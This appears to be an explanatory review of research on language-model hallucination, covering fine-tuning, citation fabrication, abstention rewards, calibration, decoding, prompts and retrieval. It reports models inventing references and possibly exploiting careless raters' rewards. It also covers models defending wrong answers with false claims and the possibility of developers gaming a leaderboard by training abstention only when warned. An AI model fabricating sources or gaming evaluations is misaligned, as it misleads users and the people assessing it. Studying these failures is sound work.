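The change to version 1.1 makes the last column harder to compare with the others. It probably affected accuracy more than guess rates, because dropping a question that a model answers correctly changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of its guess rate. But Artificial Analysis also added and repaired questions, so small differences between the columns mean little, though a drop from 50% to 11% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

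It is unclear whether the new benchmark caused that drop, because every company could see the same leaderboard, which leaves no comparison group. Google may have reacted to the benchmark, to complaints about Gemini 3 or to requests from business customers, or it may have found a better training method for unrelated reasons. If the leaderboard was responsible, it affected some companies much more than others.

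A low guess rate is also easy to reach when a model doesn't have to answer correctly as well. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. When AA-Omniscience first appeared, a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 on the benchmark's main score.

Gemini 4's caution may not carry over to ordinary conversations, where, as Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely say how confident a chatbot should be before it answers. A company could climb the leaderboard by training a model to abstain when a prompt warns against errors, even if the model still guessed when there was no warning. Researchers could check by asking Gemini 4 Carbon the same questions with and without the warning. If its guess rate stayed near 11% without the warning, the improvement would not depend on being told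 to abstain.

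## Testing the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers' models are tested on much the same public benchmarks but have very different guess rates, so differences in how companies train them probably explain part of the variation. Each stage of post-training could make a model more likely to answer for a different reason. Fine-tuning examples may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, preference training may favour answers that only look well sourced, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to abstain.

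### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the already common conjecture that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked it each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

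The model learned the unknown facts slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, these facts did almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy fell as the model learned more of them. A simple equation, in percentage points, fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of training examples that were known facts the model had learned to answer, and U is the share that were unknown facts it had learned to answer. In the most extreme case, every example was an unknown fact and training continued until the model had memorized them all. Its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

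Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also made the model worse at kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without any basis.

A newer study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a different mechanism. The researchers repeated the experiment on three small open models and tracked facts that a model knew well but that were not in its fine-tuning set. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unfamiliar facts. Accuracy did not fall when the fine-tuning set contained only familiar facts, so the unfamiliar facts caused the drop, rather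 than fine-tuning itself.

To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unfamiliar facts made the model answer without a basis, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy equally. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. In another test, with 10,000 facts, they used names with four degrees of resemblance to real ones. The drop in accuracy grew with the resemblance, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

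Their explanation is that similar names share space in the model's memory. To a first approximation, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score the model gives to "Greece" when a user asks about Milan:

change in score = learning rate × effect on "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The overlap is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two names. If enough of these small changes add up, "Greece" becomes more likely than "Italy". A random identifier overlaps little with Milan, so the model still places Milan in Italy after learning about the identifier.

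This is good evidence about how models lose facts, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. The model used to answer every test question correctly, so the experiment could not show whether it had become more likely to answer questions it had never been able to answer correctly. Its errors were failures to recall learned facts, which is a different problem from inventing a meaning for PGGB.

The effect of unfamiliar examples depends on how they are mixed with familiar ones, as well as on their number. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth. When all the examples for one attribute were unfamiliar, the models' accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Even a small number of unfamiliar examples did serious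 harm if no familiar ones of the same type remained. The models also paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a few familiar facts late in training restored that attention and reduced the errors.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning by training Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it had started. A loss of that size could hardly explain why guess rates range from 4% to about 70% among leading models.

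Most of the loss is also avoidable. When the researchers penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot, the loss fell from 15 points in the main experiment to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

The answers in the fine-tuning examples have a much larger effect on guessing. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". After training on this set, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained without this change answered every question and got 43.0% right. The change reduced errors from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but it also reduced right answers from 43% to about 36%. Training on the same unfamiliar questions can therefore lead a model to guess or to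 abstain, depending on the answers the developer supplies.

### Invented citations before and after post-training

An answer with five references looks better supported than an answer with none, and a rater who doesn't look them up can't tell an invented reference from a real one. If preference training rewards answers that look well supported, it should lead models to invent more references. Naboulsi tested this idea, registering the predictions and planned analysis before any model answered a question.

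The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Of these, 300 concerned well-known works, 300 concerned real but obscure works cited 2 to 49 times, and 300 concerned works that don't exist, so any citation offered would be false. The twelve open models came from three base models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of OLMo 2), each at four stages: before post-training, after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training, and in the final release. For the Llama models, the last stage was reinforcement learning with automatic rewards.

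Each model answered each question four times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt contained only the question, one asked for at least two academic citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer but didn't mention citations. The temperature was 0, so the models always chose the most likely token. This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented reference.

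On questions about obscure real works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after the last stage of training. Most of the increase came before preference training. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning on examples and about 17 times as high after preference training, and the last stage made no further difference. Preference training may have added to the problem, but the fine-tuning examples seem to have mattered more.

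The base models also rarely cited anything. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a reference, compared with 76.3% from the final version. An answer without references cannot contain an invented one, so part of the rise comes from the models citing more often rather than from each reference being less reliable.

Changing the prompt gives a cleaner test, because the model stays the same:

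| Models | Question only | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.04% fabricated | 0.77% fabricated |
| Post-trained | 34.18% fabricated | 73.70% fabricated |

When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing altogether, so their low rate doesn't mean they were careful. Naboulsi later added three more models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which behaved like a post-trained model. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The fall therefore doesn't hold for all base models, but the rise in post-trained models was almost the same with the extra models included.

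Length can't account for the whole effect of asking for citations, although such a request might produce longer answers with more room for references. To check this, models were also given a prompt that asked only for a long answer. Post-trained models fabricated 28.35 percentage points more often when asked for citations than when asked for length alone. The gap was still 12.64 points in the registered analysis, which mistakenly accepted some database matches without a second check.

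Naboulsi's main prediction failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to raise fabrication most on obscure works, reasoning that if rewards drive fabrication, their effect should be strongest when a real work exists but the model can't recall it. Fabrication rose about equally fast on well-known works. The odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure works, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi was looking for. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. But a crude reward for citing sources would encourage invented references on every kind of question, so the result counts against the specific prediction more than against the general idea that rewards drive fabrication.

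Naboulsi also wrote a simple program to imitate a careless rater. It judged answers only by the number of references, their format, and how plausible the author and journal names looked. The program preferred final models to base models 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of references, and nearly all of those comparisons were ties. A reward that counted references without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, although the study has no evidence that a developer used such a reward.

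Naboulsi concludes that models are "possibly, but not proven" to fabricate citations because they exploit their rewards. Another possible explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions better, and a model that always complies with a request for sources will invent them when it has none. The study could not separate these explanations because it never changed a reward. It also tested no frontier models. Naboulsi alone made the human labels used to check the automatic judge, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact rates. A better test would train two copies of a model, rewarding one for the number of references and the other for references that exist.

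### Right-or-wrong rewards and abstention

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or factual questions, software can compare each answer with a key, so a rater's taste for confident prose matters less. But the usual reward treats an abstention as a failure. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, explain how this affects GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer receives an "advantage":

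advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. A three-way reward differs only in giving 0 for an abstention. For two invented groups of four answers, the formula gives these advantages:

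| Answers in the group | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong, one abstention | Right-or-wrong | – | 0 | 0 |
| Three wrong, one abstention | Three-way | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Two right, one wrong, one abstention | Right-or-wrong | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Two right, one wrong, one abstention | Three-way | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model learns nothing from the first group, even though abstaining was its best response there. In the second group, training discourages the abstention as strongly as the error. This reward can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely. The three-way reward encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when there are more right answers than wrong, which is sensible if an error is as bad as a right answer is good.

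In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether this loss of abstention occurs in practice. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. In each prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Before and after training, they gave the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary number. All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

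They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the word problems after this training. Its accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 90% to 85% on a set of school-level questions and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition, but did not change on another test. The smallest model's behavior hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and it needed 30%. When the share was 50%, Llama 3.1's average accuracy on solvable problems dropped from 36% to 25%.

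This remedy teaches a model to recognize faulty questions, which is different from recognizing its own ignorance. The model still earned no reward for saying "I don't know" to a problem that had an answer, however hard it was. PGGB has a meaning, so a model trained this way might still invent a false one. Shi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also learned to abstain on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show that the model can tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones.

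*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) summarizes two other results that suggest the same thing. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, although this is based on only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, even though the training involved no tools. The tendency to produce something can apparently spread well beyond the subject of the training.

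### Experiments that change the reward

Wei and colleagues compared the two rewards by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same factual questions with the same algorithm, changing only the reward. This is close to an ideal test of whether scoring affects guessing, at least when the scores are used as training rewards. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without retrieval. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

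| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
| Qwen, three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% |
| Llama, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Llama, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |

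The right-or-wrong reward removed nearly all the abstentions, as expected from the algebra. It also made both models more accurate, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward cut errors by 58 points for Qwen and 43 for Llama, but it also lowered accuracy by 10 and 6 points. It avoided about six to eight errors for each right answer lost.

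Before this training began, both models guessed on nearly 80% of the questions they didn't get right. Their developers had already post-trained them, so the experiment can't show which earlier stage made them so ready to answer. A better reward can reduce guessing whatever caused it, so its success doesn't show that a poor reward was the cause. Ordinary fine-tuning is one possible source. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the reference answers instead of using reinforcement learning, it stopped abstaining entirely and its share of wrong answers rose to 75.2%.

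The three-way reward lowered accuracy on some question sets by more than the average. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, Qwen got 13.2% right with the right-or-wrong reward and only 3.6% with the three-way reward. Its share of wrong answers fell from 84.8% to 5.3%, so many users would still prefer the cautious version, but it was nearly useless for those questions. The trade-off was better when the models had retrieved documents to read. Llama's average accuracy was then 44.4% with the three-way reward, up from 37.7% before training but below the 52.2% it reached with the right-or-wrong reward.

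Wei and colleagues also varied the payment for abstaining, while a right answer still earned 1 and a wrong one −1. If r is the reward for abstaining, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The results for Llama on one question set, with retrieval, were:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
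| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Errors fall and abstentions rise at each step, as we would expect if the effect were causal. The researchers recommend a reward of 0 because it gives the highest score when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, the +0.5 reward would score higher.

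Rewarding abstention seems to work better than teaching it by example. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama to say "I don't know" to training questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, that copy abstained on 91.3% of problems, although the original model solved 83%. The copy trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. Fine-tuning itself accounts for part of the difference, since a third copy, fine-tuned only on reference answers, solved just 16.3%. The copy taught to abstain may also have lost most of its ability to do the problems, which would make abstaining reasonable.

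Ravikumar cites three other groups that trained models with three-way rewards in 2025 and 2026, so the method is no longer unusual in research.

A different approach lets the model answer everything but rewards it for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

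reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². That rises with p, so the model also has an incentive to choose its most probable answer. Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic one, an answer that is 30% likely to be right would have an expected reward of about −0.31, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong, state zero confidence and collect 0.

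Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with several paragraphs of text, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. They compared RLCR with the same training under a reward for correctness alone:

| Measure | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
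| Accuracy on six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other question sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. RLCR nearly eliminated it on the training task and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the other question sets, the ordinary reward made calibration slightly worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the error. The remaining gap of 0.21 is large, since answers given with 80% confidence might be right only about 60% of the time.

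RLCR does not reduce the number of wrong answers. About 38% of answers on the training task were wrong with RLCR, compared with 37% with the ordinary reward. Whether these wrong answers count as hallucinations depends on whether the user sees a warning, so a chatbot that hides the confidence figure would lose the benefit. A developer could instead withhold answers with low confidence, but some wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random from the training task, the right one has higher confidence about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

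Damani and colleagues also tried a version for mathematics that they first fine-tuned briefly on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew, much as Kaplan and colleagues found when fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

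## Testing decoding, prompts and retrieval

After training, a developer can still change how a model chooses its tokens, what instructions it receives, how long it reasons and whether it can look things up. These changes are easier to test than changes in training, because researchers can give the same model the same questions and change only one setting.

### How random choices cause errors

A model gives every possible next token a score, and decoding converts the scores into probabilities. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of hallucination in industrial uses, gives the standard formula:

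pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability and τ (tau) is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature favours the tokens with the highest scores, and at 0 the procedure always picks the top one. A high temperature gives less likely tokens, including false ones, a better chance of being picked.

A lower temperature reduces errors only when the model's most likely answer is right. The table shows the chance of a false answer in three invented cases in which each answer is a single token. The probabilities in the first column are for temperature 1.

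| What the model has learned | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer is the most likely (70%, with two false ones at 20% and 10%) | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| A false answer is the most likely (60%, with the true one at 30% and another false one at 10%) | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Nothing about someone's birthday, so all 365 dates are equally likely | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

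In the first case, the random draw causes every error. In the second, the model can be right only because of the random draw. In the third, the draw mostly determines which wrong date the user sees. A real example in OpenAI's 2025 preprint looks like the third case. When asked three times for a birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. A lower temperature would probably have made its answers more consistent but not more accurate.

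### Hallucination without randomness

Models still hallucinate at temperature 0, so random choice is not a necessary cause. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found this with *HalluHard*, a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more questions. Outside programming, the model must cite a source for its claims, and an automatic judge checks that the source exists and supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. For GLM-4.7, an open model, the rates were 77.1% and 77.5%. The post-trained models that invented so many references in Naboulsi's study also ran at temperature 0.

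Hallucination therefore does not require randomness. Chance mattered in the earlier account of unlearned facts because a guess can turn out to be right. At temperature 0, the model gives its single best guess instead of drawing one at random, and that guess is usually wrong too.

Randomness could still contribute to some errors. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025), which separates creative hallucinations from defective ones, reports that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the defective kind in every model tested. The largest drop was from 5.00% to 4.50%, in GPT-4o mini. However, the overall change may be small because a lower temperature corrects some answers and spoils others. Researchers could check by comparing the answers to each question at the two temperatures and counting both new and corrected errors.

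A low temperature also has drawbacks. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* warns that it may lead a model to overlook rarer diagnoses. Google advises developers to leave Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0, because lower settings can make the model loop or reason less well. The two-answer consistency check would also stop working at temperature 0, since both answers would normally be the same.

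### Errors that lead to more errors

Because a model builds on its own earlier output, an early mistake can also lead to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed how serious this problem can be in ChatGPT and GPT-4, both long since replaced. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether a state had ever had a senator from a particular college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

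The models began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No", before doing any of the work the question required. They then defended their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9685. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors they recognized.

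A model that said "No" to everything would show the same pattern on the prime numbers, since it would deny both that the number was prime and that the factor divided it. But that can't explain the other two sets, where the models wrongly said "Yes" at first and then correctly said "No" when asked to check.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 0, and errors were about as common at 0.6 and 0.9. Asking the models to think step by step before answering helped far more. Errors on the senator questions disappeared, and error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. For these questions, committing to an answer too early mattered much more than randomness in sampling.

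Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers from small open models. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one. The ratio between these two rates rose from 1.08 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. Part of this rise reflects the smaller model's higher error rate. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, so its ratio could not have been higher than 1.35. The larger model's rate was 29%. But the added risk after an unsupported claim also grew, from about 6 percentage points to 21.

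On one test, the share of unsupported claims in answers from the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's share rose from 63% to about 72%. The bigger model deteriorated faster but was still far more accurate at the end, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading.

One error following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second, because a difficult part of the topic may have caused both. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. A further experiment intervened directly while a model was writing. A stronger model scored the possible next tokens, and the procedure made a token less likely if the two models disagreed about it unusually strongly. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models.

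The experiment is good evidence that different token choices would prevent many errors. But the range is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best setting for each model. The stronger model also contributed information about which tokens to avoid. Chakrabarti kept the average disagreement between the models constant to isolate the effect of decoding, but that doesn't remove the stronger model's information, so a developer couldn't get the same improvement just by adjusting the temperature.

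Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues found that models in the research conversations later repeated 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from their first answer. Hallucination rates rose during conversations about law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, where users' requests tended to become narrower. The later questions differed from the first ones, so repeated mistakes may not explain the whole rise.

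### Longer reasoning

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so users can control step-by-step work through a setting instead of asking for it in the prompt. Fan and colleagues varied this setting on the legal questions. GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off and 28.8% at low effort. The rate was 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high, so more effort did not consistently help.

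Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at low, medium and high effort. But it cited 1,073 different sources at high effort, compared with 734 at low effort. It probably also made more claims, in which case the same rate would mean more false claims for the user to find. DeepSeek-V3.2's average rate across all four subjects was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it.

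These mixed results fit the earlier evidence that reasoning helps models calculate and recall stored facts. Reasoning can't supply an obscure court ruling that the model never learned, although it may lead the model to detect that it lacks this information.

It is uncertain whether reasoning makes models abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that it makes them abstain less, but the effect seems to vary between models. Fan and colleagues tested reasoning on 350 short questions, many of them about obscure artworks and papers or things that don't exist. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning on, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. The effect may depend on what the developer rewarded when training the model to reason.

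### Warnings in the prompt

Adding a sentence to the prompt can have a bigger effect than changing the temperature. In a 2025 study published in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave six models 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. They then repeated the cases with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, as described in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where most of the work took place.

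The trade magazine Medical Economics (2025) reports in *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* that adding a caution to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 53% to 23%, and the average for all six models from 66% to 44%. Lowering the temperature had no real effect. The models and cases were the same throughout, so this is a fair test of both changes.

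However, the study counted a response as a hallucination if it treated the invented term as real, so it measured only how readily models accept a false statement from the user. The warning addressed that same problem, and it might do little for a question like PGGB, where the user has said nothing false. Since every case contained an invented term, the results also can't show how often the warning would make a model doubt a real one, which a doctor would want to know before adding it to every prompt.

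*Grounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4.1 nano to rewrite personal documents and varied temperature and safeguards together. The safeguards combined prompt instructions with automatic checks.

| Temperature | Average incidents without safeguards | Average incidents with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

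Most of the incidents were of one type that the safeguards eliminated by design, which is why the safeguards appear to remove almost everything. Excluding that type, the total fell from 7 incidents to 3 at temperature 0 and from 9 to 6 at temperature 1.0. As the temperature increased, errors involving time rose from 1 to 4 with the safeguards on, but only from 7 to 8 without them. A high temperature may make a model less likely to follow instructions, but these numbers are too small to show this.

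### What retrieval fixes

On short factual questions, retrieval comes close to preventing hallucinations about unlearned facts. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, though about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. In the consistency-check experiment, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search. The two tests used different settings, but search probably explains most of a gap that large.

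Long answers with citations are harder. Fan and colleagues ran two models with search off and on, using the same opening questions and the same instruction to cite sources. The follow-up questions varied because another model wrote them in response to each conversation. The hallucination rates were:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: search off → on | Claude Opus 4.5: search off → on |
|---|---|---|
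| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Academic research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and reduced it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The two increases, in law for GPT-5.2 and in programming for Opus, are small enough to be due to chance. The rates are high partly because a claim fails if the cited source supports only part of it, even if the rest is true. For that reason, they aren't comparable with the error shares from SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience.

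Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making claims match their sources. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that went beyond the source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus's share of claims that went beyond the source fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models could find papers but couldn't open the PDFs, so they had real titles but had to guess at the details. Opus cited more encyclopedia pages, which it could read. This plausibly explains the difference between the models, but the researchers didn't test it by giving both models the full papers.

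### How retrieval adds errors

Companies that sell legal research tools have advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims by putting 202 preregistered questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two tools from Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4, which was given no documents. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a factual error or cited a source that didn't support it.

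The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Every system got the same questions, but the companies published few technical details, so the improvement may not be entirely due to retrieval. One of the Thomson Reuters tools appeared to run on GPT-4, so its comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat better controlled. The rates are also old, and LexisNexis released a new version after the tests ended in April 2024. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), on the legal website LLRX, urges caution because the researchers seem to have tested earlier versions of the products.

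Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist. It returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short document used the word "judge" nine times. The search had found the wrong document, and the model then followed the question in naming Wilgarten as the author, although Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. Without retrieval, a model might have invented a case, but a busy lawyer is less likely to notice the mistake when the citation is real.

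A document can also be relevant but out of date. In another answer, a tool relied on a real decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court has since overturned. To avoid this error, the system needed to check whether the law had changed. Better reading would not have helped, because the description was in the document.

Retrieval removes one component cause but introduces several others, including bad search results, misread documents and outdated sources. When the search finds nothing useful, the model must still either answer or abstain, so retrieval and abstention may work better together.

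### The same model with different tools

Retrieval depends on the documents and on the harness, the software around the model that determines which tools it can use and what information enters its prompt. In *AgenticFinBench*, NashNova Research ran 18 combinations of model and harness on the same financial requests. The share of responses with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 0.9% to 47.0%.

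In a comparison of three models on three harnesses, the harness accounted for 28.6% of the variation in true claims that had no support in what the agent retrieved, and the model accounted for 8.8%. Such claims aren't hallucinations under the benchmark's definition, so these figures don't show that the harness matters more than the model for hallucination. The harnesses also differed in their instructions, tools and reasoning settings, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

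A model with a search tool also won't always use it. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool calls in 9.6% of its responses with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, but in 56.5% with OpenAI's Codex. More calls don't guarantee fewer errors either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on the Pi harness, typically made about 20 calls per response, and 41.7% of its responses contained a hallucinated claim. GPT-6 Astra, on Codex, typically made three calls, and 0.9% of its responses contained one. These two setups differ in both model and harness, so either could be the cause of the gap.

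A model can give a false answer even after retrieving the right information. When asked to analyse the toy company Pop Mart, Kimi K3 retrieved figures implying that the share price had fallen by about 17% since the start of the year, but it reported a rise of 16.6%. A short program that recalculated each percentage from the retrieved prices would probably have prevented this error. A better data source would not have, because the model already had the right figures.

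## Testing whether models know what they do not know

Abstaining and searching both work best if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The four chatbots that kept guessing despite large stated penalties may have lacked a good way to distinguish their right answers from wrong ones, or had one and not used it.

### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers blame calibration for hallucination and also recommend it as a cure, but they use the word in two senses. In the proof that a calibrated base model must produce some false statements, "calibrated" means that the text the model writes follows roughly the same probabilities as its training text.

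In the second sense, a chatbot is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. This kind of calibration can reduce hallucination, because the chatbot can withhold an answer or warn the user when its confidence is low.

A model can be calibrated in both senses and still hallucinate. This can happen, for instance, when the model assigns equal probability to 365 birthdays, decoding selects one, and the user sees the date without its probability.

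### Calibration without discrimination

Even well-calibrated confidence can be useless for finding errors. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

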